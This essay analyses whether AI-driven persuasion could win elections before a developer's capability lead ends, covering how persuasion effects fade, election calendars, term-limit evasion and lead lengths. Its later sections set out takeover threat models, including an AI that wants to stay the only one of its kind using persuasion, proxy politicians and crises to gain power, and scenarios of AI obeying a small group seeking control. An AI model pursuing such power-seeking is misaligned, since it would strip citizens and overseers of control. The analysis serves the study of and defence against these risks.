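This gives 4 points after one month, 0.04 after six and almost nothing after twelve. The last two figures extrapolate far beyond a one-month follow-up, and the ten-month survey suggests that they are too low. At this rate, the survey's initial 12.9 points would have shrunk to about 0.001, but 1.9 remained.

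Fading therefore seems to slow after the first month. If 40 per cent of the effect is left after one month and 14 per cent after ten, the remaining effect must shrink by about 11 per cent a month in between. The table compares this with the simple assumption and with the opposite extreme, in which whatever survives the first month is permanent.

| Assumption | After 1 month | After 6 months | After 12 months |
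|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the remaining effect fades every month | 4.0 points | 0.04 points | Almost 0 |
| 60% fades in the first month, then 11% a month | 4.0 points | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 60% fades in the first month, then nothing | 4.0 points | 4.0 points | 4.0 points |

The middle row fits the evidence best, but it combines two studies that used different AI models, and its twelve-month figure is an extrapolation. The margin of error in the ten-month survey is by itself wide enough that the effect left after a year could be anywhere from 0.2 to 2.3 points. If persuasion about candidates fades at the same pace as persuasion about policies, an initial effect of 3.9 points for an American presidential candidate would shrink to about 1.3 points after one month, 0.7 after six and 0.4 after twelve.

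Under the middle assumption, a newcomer who persuaded people just before the House filing deadline would have 1.8 of the original 10 points left on election day, while a prime minister who called an election for three weeks later might still have about 6.

A more persuasive AI would have a larger initial effect. But if people still kept only 14 per cent of that effect after ten months, the AI would have to move them about 70 points at first for 10 points to remain. Few people have room to move that far on a 100-point scale. One burst of persuasion is therefore unlikely to win an election most of a year later, unless something reinforces the new opinions.

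### What opponents can do with the time

A wait before an election also gives opponents time to respond. Britain's Labour Party used that time to change its leader and overtake Reform UK in the polls.

False claims may also be exposed before the vote. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI, under the settings that made it most persuasive, made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, nearly 30 per cent of them inaccurate. Listeners are unlikely to catch these errors themselves. In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, people whose partner had made more inaccurate claims were hardly more likely to think it had lied. Delay therefore helps only if journalists or rival parties check the claims and voters hear the corrections.

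Opponents can try to discredit the persuader as well. DiGiuseppe and Robison found in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) that chatbots persuade people less when they seem politically biased. But the effect of warning people about bias may not last. Psychologists have long debated a "sleeper effect", in which people forget where a claim came from sooner than they forget the claim itself. The effect of corrections can fade too, so opponents may have to repeat them.

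Real supporters may also be harder to lose than volunteers in an experiment, because they may join a party, argue with friends and keep hearing from people who agree with them. Călin Georgescu's voters in Romania, for example, did not return to the older parties before the rerun.

### Repeating the message

The wait before an election also gives persuaders more time. Olejnik (2026) argues in *Weaponising AI* that AI has made influence campaigns cheap enough to run continuously, and that one laptop could run an automated system that talks to voters. A continuous campaign doesn't need any single conversation to have a lasting effect, as long as it can reach voters again shortly before they vote.

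Repetition could make a long wait useful to the persuader. Suppose it talks to each voter once a month for a year, with the last conversation just before the election, and each conversation moves opinion by 10 points. If the effects fade as in the middle row of the table, the last conversation contributes 10 points and the earlier eleven add 26, for a total of 36. That is probably far too high, because it assumes the twelfth conversation works as well as the first. People who already agree have less room to move, and the persuader may run out of new arguments.

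There is little evidence on how much repetition adds to persuasion, because most earlier experiments measured a single exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) leave the question to future research. *Talk2AI* (2026) provides data for studying it, with more than 30,000 turns of conversation between people and AI over several sessions.

In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect built up over the eight weeks. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as users who gave it the fewest, but their opinions did not change more. This is weak evidence about a more forceful campaign, because the chatbot typically wrote only 54 words about basic income in a conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive conversation.

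Timing may matter more than the number of conversations. The field experiment's effect was 0.099 standard deviations among users who had an opening to discuss basic income in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the week before it. This is consistent with an effect that fades within days. But users' own behaviour determined which group they were in, so other differences between the groups could explain the gap.

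A persuader also has to get voters to listen. Simon argues in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy* that people are sceptical of political messages and have little attention to spare for them. In the last week of September 2026, only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with the chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

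A company that controlled a popular chatbot could make it raise politics more often, but users might notice. Even in the field experiment, where the chatbot was restrained, the users it tried to persuade found it more biased and were less willing to keep using it or recommend it. The longer such a campaign has to run before an election, the more chances users have to notice it and switch to another chatbot, and outside auditors to expose it.

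## When the calendar is changed, suspended or ignored

An estimate of the wait for a change of power holds only if the election takes place on its legal date. Parliaments have lengthened their own terms, presidents have rewritten the limits on their time in office, and governments at war have postponed elections for years. A government with a large enough majority can sometimes make such changes in an evening, but people outside office rarely can.

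### Who can change the dates

A country may fix its election dates in the constitution or in ordinary law, or leave them to an election authority. The ACE Project notes that dates set by an authority are easier to change than dates set by law. Most democracies protect their constitutions with supermajority requirements and delays, which Goplerud and Schleiter describe as a defence against changes made for short-term party advantage.

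In the United States, Congress sets the date of federal elections by ordinary law and could move it. But postponing an election would not keep the president or outgoing members of Congress in office, because the Twentieth Amendment ends their terms in January whether or not anyone has been elected to replace them.

The table shows what it takes to lengthen a legislature's term in five countries.

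| Country | Requirement | Shortest realistic time |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | An ordinary law that both houses pass | Days |
| New Zealand | Three-quarters of all MPs, or a majority in a referendum | Days, if enough MPs agree |
| Israel | 80 of 120 members, and only while special circumstances prevent an election | Days |
| Norway | A proposal before one election and a two-thirds vote after it | About a year |
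| United States | Two-thirds of each house of Congress, then 38 of the 50 states | 100 days, the record for any amendment |

New Zealand and Israel can change most of their constitutional rules easily, but both specially protect the length of a parliament. In New Zealand, a simple majority of MPs could remove this protection by repealing the section that requires a three-quarters vote. In Britain, the House of Lords can only delay most bills, but it can veto any bill that would extend a parliament beyond five years. A prime minister could try to get round the veto by appointing enough new members to the Lords.

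A constitution can be amended quickly even when the required majority is high. In March 2025 both chambers of Germany's parliament amended the constitution's borrowing limits by the required two-thirds, eight days after the first debate. The outgoing Bundestag voted on the change after an election, because the parties behind it would not have had two-thirds in the new Bundestag. This would be impossible in Norway, where an election must take place between the proposal of a constitutional amendment and the final vote.

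### The parliament that gave itself four more years

From 1694, English law required a new parliament at least every three years. The Whigs won the British election of 1715 by 341 seats to 217. The new parliament first met on 17 March, so it had to end by March 1718. After a rebellion in favour of the exiled Stuart family, the Whigs did not want to risk an election so soon. In May 1716 they passed the Septennial Act, which raised the maximum length of a parliament to seven years and applied the new limit to the parliament then sitting. Their stated reason was the cost of frequent elections.

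On the day the Septennial Act became law in 1716, the longest possible wait for Britain's next general election rose from 22 months to 70. The sitting parliament lasted until 10 March 1722, a week short of its new limit, and the Whigs won the election that followed. The seven-year maximum remained until 1911, when Parliament reduced it to five years.

In *The Federalist 53*, Madison used the act to explain what Americans would gain from a written constitution. He contrasted a constitution "established by the people and unalterable by the government" with a law that the government can both make and change.

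### El Salvador's amendments of July 2025

El Salvador used to have a rule much like Norway's. One legislature had to approve a constitutional amendment, and the next had to ratify it. President Nayib Bukele's party, Nuevas Ideas ("New Ideas"), used this procedure to abolish the rule. The outgoing Legislative Assembly approved the change in April 2024, and its successor ratified it in January 2025. After that, a single assembly could take both steps.

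On 31 July 2025 El Salvador's Nuevas Ideas party proposed amendments to allow unlimited presidential re-election, lengthen the president's term from five years to six, and abolish the runoff. The Assembly approved and ratified them between 4:34 and 9:57 p.m. that day, according to El Salvador Now's *Nuevas Ideas relied on Diario Oficial certifications to ratify constitutional amendments* (2025). The amendments had to appear in the official gazette before ratification. The party's leader in the Assembly held up certificates of publication, although the latest issue on the gazette's website was a week old. Confidencial (2025) reported that the Assembly waived its normal procedure and approved the proposals without studying them.

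Salvadoran legislators passed the amendments by 57 votes to 3, so only a threshold close to unanimity would have stopped them. The old rule would have delayed them by requiring the next assembly to ratify them. Because legislators serve three-year terms, ratification would have had to wait 21 months, until a newly elected assembly took office in May 2027.

The amendments also brought the next presidential election forward from 2029 to 2027. International IDEA's *El Salvador* (2025) explains that a transitional provision cuts Bukele's current term, which was due to end on 1 June 2029, from five years to three so that presidential, legislative and local elections can take place together. Opponents lost two years of preparation, and a popular president can face the voters sooner. If Bukele wins, his new term will run until 2033, four years after the term voters gave him in 2024 was due to end.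 A government can therefore use the calendar against its rivals by shortening a term as well as by extending one.

### How often presidents try to stay

A president who evades a term limit usually still has to win elections, so the election dates may not change. But these attempts show how well constitutional limits on time in office restrain presidents. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) examined 234 cases since 2000, in 106 countries, in which a president's last permitted term was due to end. They found 60 attempts to evade the limit, 40 of which succeeded. They estimate that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last term tried to stay, rising to about half outside the strongest democracies.

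| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Persuading courts to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor whom the old president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopting a new constitution and counting terms from zero | 5 | 5 |
| Delaying the election | 3 | 3 |

None of these leaders openly ignored the constitution. Versteeg and colleagues point out that anyone can tell when a president's term has ended, so a president who simply stayed would give opponents an obvious violation to protest against. Even China's government, which routinely disregards the constitution's promise of free speech, amended the constitution to remove the presidential term limit before Xi Jinping's second term ended.

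All sixteen presidents who tried to abolish term limits by amendment succeeded, while eleven of the fifteen who asked for one extra term failed. The most likely explanation is that only very powerful presidents attempt abolition.

Strict amendment rules have not always protected term limits. In Rwanda, changing the president's term required three-quarters of both chambers and a referendum. In 2015 President Paul Kagame's supporters met both conditions, winning more than 98 per cent of the referendum vote for an amendment that could keep him in office until 2034. Tunisia's 2014 constitution banned any amendment of its presidential term limits, but President Kais Saied replaced the whole constitution in 2022. He kept a two-term limit, though the ban could not have stopped him from dropping it. High thresholds can also preserve bad rules. In Togo, amending the constitution required four-fifths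 of the legislature, or two-thirds and a referendum, which frustrated efforts to restore term limits.

Public resistance explains twelve of the fifteen failed amendments. In Paraguay in 2017, the Senate approved a proposal to let President Horacio Cartes run again. Cartes had won support beyond his own party partly because two former presidents also wanted to return. Protesters set fire to part of the Congress building, one protester died, and Cartes gave up the plan. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only court to block an attempt, when Álvaro Uribe sought a third term in 2010. Courts helped the president in 30 per cent of the successful attempts.

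Many of the countries in the study were weak democracies or not democracies, so the two-thirds success rate is a poor guide to what would happen in Norway or the United States. The finding about public resistance matters more widely. An actor that could persuade most of the population would win a referendum more easily and face smaller protests, which would weaken the protection that has worked best.

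### After the first victory

A party with a large majority can rewrite a filing deadline that would keep a candidate who was a day late out of an entire election. Of the 60 attempts to evade term limits that Versteeg and colleagues found, 46 came from leaders who had first won power in democratic elections, so the danger to the calendar often begins after a newcomer has won once.

Bukele became president of El Salvador in June 2019, when his new party had no seats in the Assembly, and he had to wait 23 months for a majority there. On 1 May 2021, the day the newly elected Assembly first met, his party and its allies replaced the judges of the constitutional court. Four months later, on 3 September, the new judges ruled that he could seek a second consecutive term. The Washington Examiner's *El Salvador approves indefinite presidential reelection and extends terms to six years* (2025) notes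 that he then won re-election overwhelmingly, despite a constitutional ban.

It is worth estimating how soon a winner could change a country's rules as well as how soon a newcomer could win. A British government could introduce a bill to extend Parliament as soon as it took office, though it would need the consent of the Lords. In the United States, a new party would have to wait until at least its second Senate election, and would then have to persuade 38 states to ratify a constitutional amendment. Staggered Senate terms therefore slow changes to the election calendar as well as turnover in the Senate.

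### When a vote is impossible

Election rules that no one could ever suspend would also cause problems. People cannot safely queue to vote under bombardment or in a flood, and soldiers and refugees who had no say might not accept the result. India and South Africa both allow officials to postpone elections in a crisis, according to ACE Project. Israel postponed its October 1973 election by two months because of a war.

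Britain held no general election during either world war. The parliament elected in December 1910 sat until 1918, and the one elected in 1935 sat until 1945. During the Second World War, Parliament extended its own term five times, by a year each, so MPs had to defend the decision again every autumn. For most of both wars the main parties governed together, which made it harder for one of them to use the delay to keep the others out of government.

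#### Ukraine since 2022

Ukraine has been under martial law since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, and Ukrainian law forbids national elections under it. The country was due to elect a parliament in October 2023 and a president in March 2024. President Volodymyr Zelensky's five-year term would normally have ended in May 2024. In February 2025 parliament passed a resolution confirming that he remains in office until martial law ends (JURIST, *Ukraine parliament says no elections during wartime under martial law*, 2025).

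Ukraine's parliament has to renew martial law about every 90 days. On 26 October 2026 it did so for the 21st time, extending martial law until 29 January 2027, according to iPress's *Рада продовжила воєнний стан та мобілізацію до 29 січня 2027 року*. Each renewal also prolongs the legislators' own time in office, so they have a conflict of interest when they vote on it.

There is good evidence that Ukraine's reason for delaying elections is genuine. Donald Trump urged Ukraine in October 2026 to elect a new leader. Zelensky offered to hold elections if Russia agreed to a complete 60-day ceasefire, and the Kremlin refused, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine weighs online voting for frontline troops and occupied areas* (2026). Ukraine's parliament, the Verkhovna Rada (2026), reported in May that a working group that includes parliamentary parties, election officials and civil society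 organisations agrees that a vote under martial law is impossible. In a March 2026 poll cited in Hvylya's *Ukraine rules out 2026 presidential elections defying Trump's demands*, 69 per cent of Ukrainians wanted elections only after a final peace agreement, and 12 per cent wanted them immediately.

Newcomers seeking office in Ukraine don't know how long they will have to wait, because elections depend on when martial law ends. Current law requires a parliamentary election within 60 days of that date and a presidential one within 90, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Law on elections during martial law to be applied once*. Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine defies Trump, rules out presidential elections in 2026* (2026) reports that a working group agreed the campaign should start no earlier than six months after a ceasefire and the passage of a new election law. Even if both were in place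 at the end of 2026, campaigning would not begin until the middle of 2027.

#### Delay as a pretext

In Angola, a real emergency turned into an excuse for delaying elections. The country's long civil war ended in 2002, the year President José Eduardo dos Santos's term was due to expire. He stayed in office without a presidential election until 2012, and the government repeatedly argued that the country needed more time to prepare. Versteeg and colleagues regard so long a delay as exceptional, since most leaders run out of believable reasons within a couple of years.

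Outsiders can judge a postponement more easily if everyone can see the emergency, opposition parties support the delay, and the delay expires unless legislators vote to renew it. Israel's law adds a useful restriction by requiring that an extension last no longer than the circumstances that prevent the election.

### What to check in a given country

The text of a constitution gives only part of the answer. Someone assessing how firmly a country's dates are fixed should look at four things:

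- **Amendment threshold:** Work out how many votes, as well as how many seats, a party would need to reach it. In Hungary in 2010, the Fidesz alliance won 53 per cent of the vote but 68 per cent of the seats, enough to amend the constitution alone. Find out, too, what majority can change the amendment rule itself.
- **Built-in delay:** Look for a compulsory election between the first and final votes. A waiting period of a few weeks gives opponents time to organise but gives voters no chance to replace the legislators. Check whether a declaration of emergency would suspend the usual procedure.
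- **Control of elections:** Find out who appoints the officials who set dates and register candidates, and who can dismiss them. In the United States, states and local governments run federal elections, so a president cannot cancel one by giving orders to a single national authority.
- **Courts:** See whether judges have ever enforced an election date, and how quickly a new majority could replace them. In 2021 South Africa's election commission asked the Constitutional Court for permission to hold local elections after the legal deadline because of the pandemic. The court refused, and the country voted on 1 November, within the deadline.

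## What the wait means for an actor whose AI lead lasts months

If an AI-advantaged actor stays ahead for only six months, its lead will usually end before an American election can bring it to power. A popular candidate already on the ballot has about a 7 per cent chance of becoming president within six months of a random date, and about a 17 per cent chance of taking a House seat. But some leads may last longer than six months, and an actor may not care which country it wins power in first. People already in office can also give it much of what it wants without an election.

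### How far ahead the leading developers are

A lead can mean the time a developer spends in first place, or the time its rivals need to reach its current level. If every rival is always three months behind, the leader may stay in first place for years, but it will have each new ability to itself for at most three months.

AI developers have rarely held first place for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped an index of AI capabilities for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. The Decoder reports that first place has changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it, with a median stay of about seven weeks. In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had the same model score, 174, in Parekh's *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026).

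Followers take longer to reach the leaders' level. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a useful comparison because opposition parties, journalists and election officials could use them too. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date when a publicly available proprietary model first matched its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

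Other estimates are higher. Epoch AI puts the average open-weight delay since January 2026 at four months. Its *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities, so the delay varies by skill. Epoch AI also reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a delay of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Public scores may therefore understate the delay.

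None of these figures measures persuasion, and all compare released models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Forethought noted in 2025 that companies already used new models internally for months before releasing them, so an executive with access to an unreleased model could have a longer lead than public scores show. Six months is a reasonable middle value for the delay, but it overstates the gap between the two leading American companies if their private models are as close as their public ones.

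### If AI research speeds up

AI now helps to build better AI, which could lengthen or shorten a lead. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying this effect at Anthropic. Its main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

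The estimate is uncertain. Progress was between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before, depending on how METR analysed the test scores, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when the analysis included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

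How acceleration affects a lead depends on whether rivals speed up as well. Suppose a rival is *g* months behind at the old pace of progress. For the next *t* months the leader works at *s* times the old pace and the rival at *r* times. If the rival then continues at the same speed, the time it needs to reach the leader's current level is:

delay = (g + (s − r) × t) / r

If the leader doubles its pace for a year while a rival that starts three months behind does not speed up, the lead grows to 15 months. If the leader speeds up to only 1.4 times its old pace and the rival still does not speed up, the lead grows to about eight months. If both double their pace, the lead shrinks to six weeks, because the rival covers the same distance in half the time.

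Rivals with good AI of their own will probably speed up too, which makes the last case more likely among the leading companies. The first case is more likely if one company has much better research systems than everyone else and keeps them to itself. A leader might also stay ahead for a long time if the best AI needed more computing power than any rival could afford.

Policy also affects how long a lead lasts. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that Chinese developers owe part of their progress to American technology, including smuggled chips and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Blocking these sources could widen the gap. Forethought warns that a leading company could extend its lead by buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors, or sabotaging them. It also warns that a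 government could create a lead of many years by merging its country's AI projects.

Some forecasters expect the acceleration to become extreme very soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. The term means roughly an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence could follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and that many people remain sceptical. One reason for caution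 is that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work.

If these forecasts are right, the most important year will fall between two American general elections. The current president and the Congress that voters elected last month will still be in office.

### The chance that an election falls within the lead

If the lead lasts six months, the formula for a fixed calendar gives a candidate already on the ballot a chance of (6 − 2.5) / 48, or 7 per cent, for the presidency and (6 − 2) / 24, or 17 per cent, for the House. A newcomer who still has to meet a filing deadline has no chance of either, because the shortest possible wait is 13.5 months for the presidency and 10 months for the House.

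These figures are right if the danger is that someone will hold public office while also having an AI no one else has, but too low if the danger is that an actor with an AI lead will win an election. A candidate who wins in November still takes office in January, even if their backer loses its lead in December. The chance that the election falls within the lead is the length of the lead divided by the length of the term, which is 13 per cent for the presidency and 25 per cent for the House.

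| Length of lead | President takes office within it | Presidential vote within it | House members take office within it | House vote within it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks | 0% | 3% | 0% | 7% |
| 3 months | 1% | 6% | 4% | 13% |
| 6 months | 7% | 13% | 17% | 25% |
| 10 months | 16% | 21% | 33% | 42% |
| 14 months | 24% | 29% | 50% | 58% |

The lead may not have to last until the vote. Experiments suggest that part of the effect of persuasion lasts for months, so an actor that lost its lead in September could still benefit in November. But the remaining effect would probably be small, and rivals would have had those weeks to respond with equally good AI.

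Fixed terms make it unlikely that an actor will win office during a short lead, but they also let an actor that does win keep the office long after its lead has ended. A president elected with the help of a six-month lead serves for four years, eight times as long as the lead lasted.

The percentages describe a lead that begins on an unknown date, and knowing the date makes the answer much more definite. A six-month lead that began today would end in early June 2027, before any general election for Congress or the presidency, so its chance of covering one would be zero. A six-month lead would cover both the next presidential election and the inauguration only if it began between 20 July and 7 November 2028. Anyone who expects the decisive lead to arrive in 2027 therefore has less reason to worry about the next presidential election than about the people now in office.

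Flexible terms give an outsider a somewhat better chance than the US presidency does. Under British rules, about a month passes between the deadline for candidates to enter and the handover, so an election would have to be called in the first five months of a six-month lead to be useful. Parliaments with flexible terms last 3.3 years on average, or about 40 months, so a newcomer who is not yet on the ballot has roughly a 5 in 40 chance, or 13 per cent, of getting an election in time. A government that chooses the date could lower that chance by waiting.

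### Eleven elections a year

A long wait in each country offers much less protection against an actor willing to start in any country. Schleiter's survey covers 39 parliamentary democracies. Their parliaments last about 3.6 years on average, which falls between her figures for flexible and semi-fixed terms. Together, these countries therefore hold about eleven national elections a year, or about one every five weeks.

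A six-month lead would cover about 5.4 of these elections. If their dates are independent, the chance that at least one falls within the lead is 1 − e^(−5.4), or more than 99 per cent. For a lead of seven weeks, the median stay at the top of Epoch's index, the chance is about 77 per cent. If the actor needs a month to get a candidate onto the ballot and another month for the handover, the remaining four months of a six-month lead would cover about 3.6 elections, and the chance of at least one is about 97 per cent.

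Some of these elections would be more useful to win than others. The survey leaves out the United States, which has a presidential system and is home to the leading AI developers. Most of the 39 countries could not order an American company to do anything, and several have fewer people than a large city. If only five of them were worth winning, the chance that at least one would hold an election during a six-month lead would be about 53 per cent.

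A small state can offer an AI developer land and electricity for data centres, public money, and friendly laws. If it belongs to the European Union, it can also block joint decisions that require unanimity, including sanctions.

The actor would need a suitable ally in each country as well as an election there. AI can translate a message into Estonian or Portuguese overnight, but it cannot create a local politician with a record and a party. Each surprising victory would also alert the countries that vote later, which might tighten their rules on campaign spending or online advertising within a few months.

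The calculation matters most for a company or an AI system that operates worldwide. A domestic politician with better AI can usually seek power in only one country, so only that country's wait matters to them.

### Whether persuasion is too slow to matter

People who debate AI takeover online disagree about whether an AI could practically gain power by winning over a society. Some think that even superhuman persuasion would be too slow. Several AI companies are within months of one another, so an AI that wanted to remain the only one of its kind would have only months to stop its rivals from catching up. Persuasion alone might let it steer a country wherever it liked if it had enough time. Otherwise, persuasion would only be a first step, useful for winning the cooperation of its own developer or a government, and something faster would have to follow.

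That argument fits elections, since most waits are much longer than six months. It fits less well with changes of leader between elections, such as the one that made Andy Burnham prime minister in 67 days.

On another view, the value of political power depends on how quickly AI improves. If AI went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in a few days, elections and parliaments would have no time to play a part. If the change took months or years, an AI or its owner might still need resources, legal protection and physical security for a time, and political power would be a good way to get them. Political change can happen within weeks when enough people in power want it. If AI improved this slowly, the length of a term would matter a great deal.

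The most detailed exchange is in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an essay that grew out of its author's conversation with a friend. The friend believed there is "mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient financial market, traders quickly exploit easy profits until they disappear. The friend thought easy routes to power disappear in the same way, because rivals notice them and push back. People change their behaviour when something strange begins to happen, whereas a computer may run normally until the moment someone hacks it.

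The essay replies that a few people, including Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon, have overcome this resistance without AI. An AI could choose a promising politician to act for it, or support many at once and focus on those who made progress. If luck was important to these leaders' success, the AI could keep trying until it was lucky too. The essay also predicts that AI will cause crises, for example through unemployment, and societies are easiest to overturn during crises.

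The historical examples show that societies do not always adapt in time, but they offer less evidence about fast electoral victories. Lenin and Bonaparte seized power by force. Hitler's party never won a majority in a free election, and President Hindenburg appointed him chancellor in January 1933, nearly ten years after his failed coup in Munich. The essay notes that Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his chance. An actor whose AI lead lasts six months cannot use a strategy that depends on years of failed attempts. It would need either a much longer lead or a lot of luck with its first few allies.

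One reader of the essay suggested that AI may become superhuman at mathematics long before it becomes superhuman at persuasion, because evolution has already made people very good at persuading each other. Experiments have since weakened that objection by finding AI more persuasive than expert humans in written conversations, although most of the effect fades. Another reader thought that if everyone had persuasive AI, more people would compete for influence, which would spread power more widely. That could be true once rivals catch up, but it offers no protection while one actor is still ahead.

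The friend's view is more convincing the longer the wait, because rivals need time to notice a new form of influence and respond to it.

### Influence over people already in office

An actor that wants particular decisions may be able to get them without winning office, by advising or financing the people who already hold it or by making itself indispensable to them. An official can sign a contract or an executive order on any working day.

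*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes how the head of a fictional AI company gains power in the United States mostly without elections. The president sets up a committee to oversee the company in late 2027. In early 2028, the government effectively closes rival American projects and gives their computing power to the company. An ally of the chief executive wins the presidential election as scheduled in November 2028 and makes him a special adviser. The chief executive gradually becomes the real ruler, while the new president keeps the formal authority.

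Every election in the scenario takes place on time. In early 2028 the company is three to six months ahead of its American rivals, so under normal competition they would have reached its early-2028 level before polling day. The calendar fails to protect the country because a sitting president removes the rivals before they can catch up. That decision comes many months before the vote and extends the company's lead, which then helps to win the election.

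The scenario relies on strong assumptions: the chief executive must want to take over, the company's AI must pursue the goals he gives it, and the plan must go undetected. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that a takeover would be harder if several teams stayed close in AI capability. A scenario cannot show how likely such a takeover is, but the project's members put the chance that an AI company's chief executive becomes a dictator at between 2 and 20 per cent, assuming AI itself does not take over.

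Rose Hadshar's scenario, in which elections continue but a small group makes the important decisions, is more gradual. In the interview with Qureshi, she says the danger comes largely from people losing their bargaining power as workers. Citizens today have some power over governments and companies because both need their work. If AI could do almost all of that work, a strike or a refusal to cooperate would no longer put much pressure on the people in charge.

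Hadshar also argues that today's checks on power developed over centuries to work at human speed. A court that takes a year to rule, a legislature that holds an inquiry after the fact, or an election held every four years may have little effect on organisations that can plan and act many times faster.

This outcome is far from certain. Almost everyone would lose if a tiny group controlled these decisions, and Hadshar thinks AI tools might help a large majority organise more quickly than it can now. That majority could act through elections, among other ways, if the winners still had real power over AI companies.

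### Taking power outside elections

The Forethought report, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, deals with actors who ignore the rules altogether. Rulers have always depended on people such as soldiers, civil servants and ordinary workers, who might refuse an illegal order. The report's central concern is that very advanced AI systems could replace these people and obey one person or a small group, either openly or in secret. It also warns that a few people might keep the most capable AI to themselves. The report describes AI far more capable than anything available when it was published in April 2025, and two of its three main risks arise only if governments or armed forces use such AI widely.

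Election dates offer little protection against a coup because the people who stage one do not wait for a vote. More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but they have been rare in mature democracies. Tom Davidson said in episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, that these democracies have proved fairly resistant to military coups but less resistant to elected leaders who gradually remove the limits on their own power, as in Hungary and Venezuela.

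A fixed term can help a sitting leader whose AI lead lasts only months. Suppose a US president gains exclusive control of the best AI at a random point in the term and keeps it for six months. There is an 87 per cent chance that no presidential election falls in that period, and a 75 per cent chance that no congressional election does. The president would therefore usually stay in office throughout the lead, whereas an outsider with an equally short lead would usually have no chance to take office before it ended. Impeachment remains possible, but legislators would have to act against a president who may have better information and advice than they do.

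The report recommends measures that would shorten the lead rather than the wait. Developers would share advanced capabilities with several independent groups, including both the executive and the legislature, and governments would buy AI for critical systems from more than one company. The report also advises against merging AI projects unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. If an opposition party, a court and an election commission all have AI as good as the president's, the president has close to no lead over them, and the date of the next election matters less.

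These measures also carry risks. Sharing the most dangerous capabilities widely could help terrorists, so the report accepts restrictions on some of them. Hadshar adds that rules designed to stop one group from seizing power may strengthen another. For example, close government supervision of AI companies makes a takeover by a company less likely but gives officials more opportunity to misuse the companies' AI.

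### Voters who want a change sooner

Fixed terms also delay voters who have good reason to want a new leader. Suppose a serious AI accident in March 2027 convinces most Americans that their president cannot handle the technology. They could not elect a new one until November 2028, and the winner would not take office until 20 January 2029, 22 months after the accident.

Faster progress makes that delay a bigger problem. If AI develops at twice its former pace, those 22 months bring as much change as 44 months used to. A president elected in November for their views on AI could face quite different systems by the following summer, and campaign promises about AI may be out of date before anyone can keep them.

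Many defenders already hold office, which gives them one advantage over an outsider. Legislators, judges and regulators can respond to a new danger without waiting for an election, and House members have a strong reason to listen because they face voters every two years. But the president's veto limits what the new Democratic majorities in Congress can do about AI.

A long wait does more good than harm if sudden majorities are usually the product of manipulation, but it mainly protects failed leaders if those majorities are usually a reasonable response to a real danger. People may not know which is happening at the time, especially if the same AI systems help them understand the news.

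Norway's constitution separates the two kinds of delay better than the American one. Parliamentary terms are fixed, so a suddenly popular outsider cannot get an early election, but parliament can dismiss the government at any time, so the country need not keep a failing prime minister for four years. The drawback is that an actor who wants to change the government needs to persuade only 85 of the 169 members of parliament.
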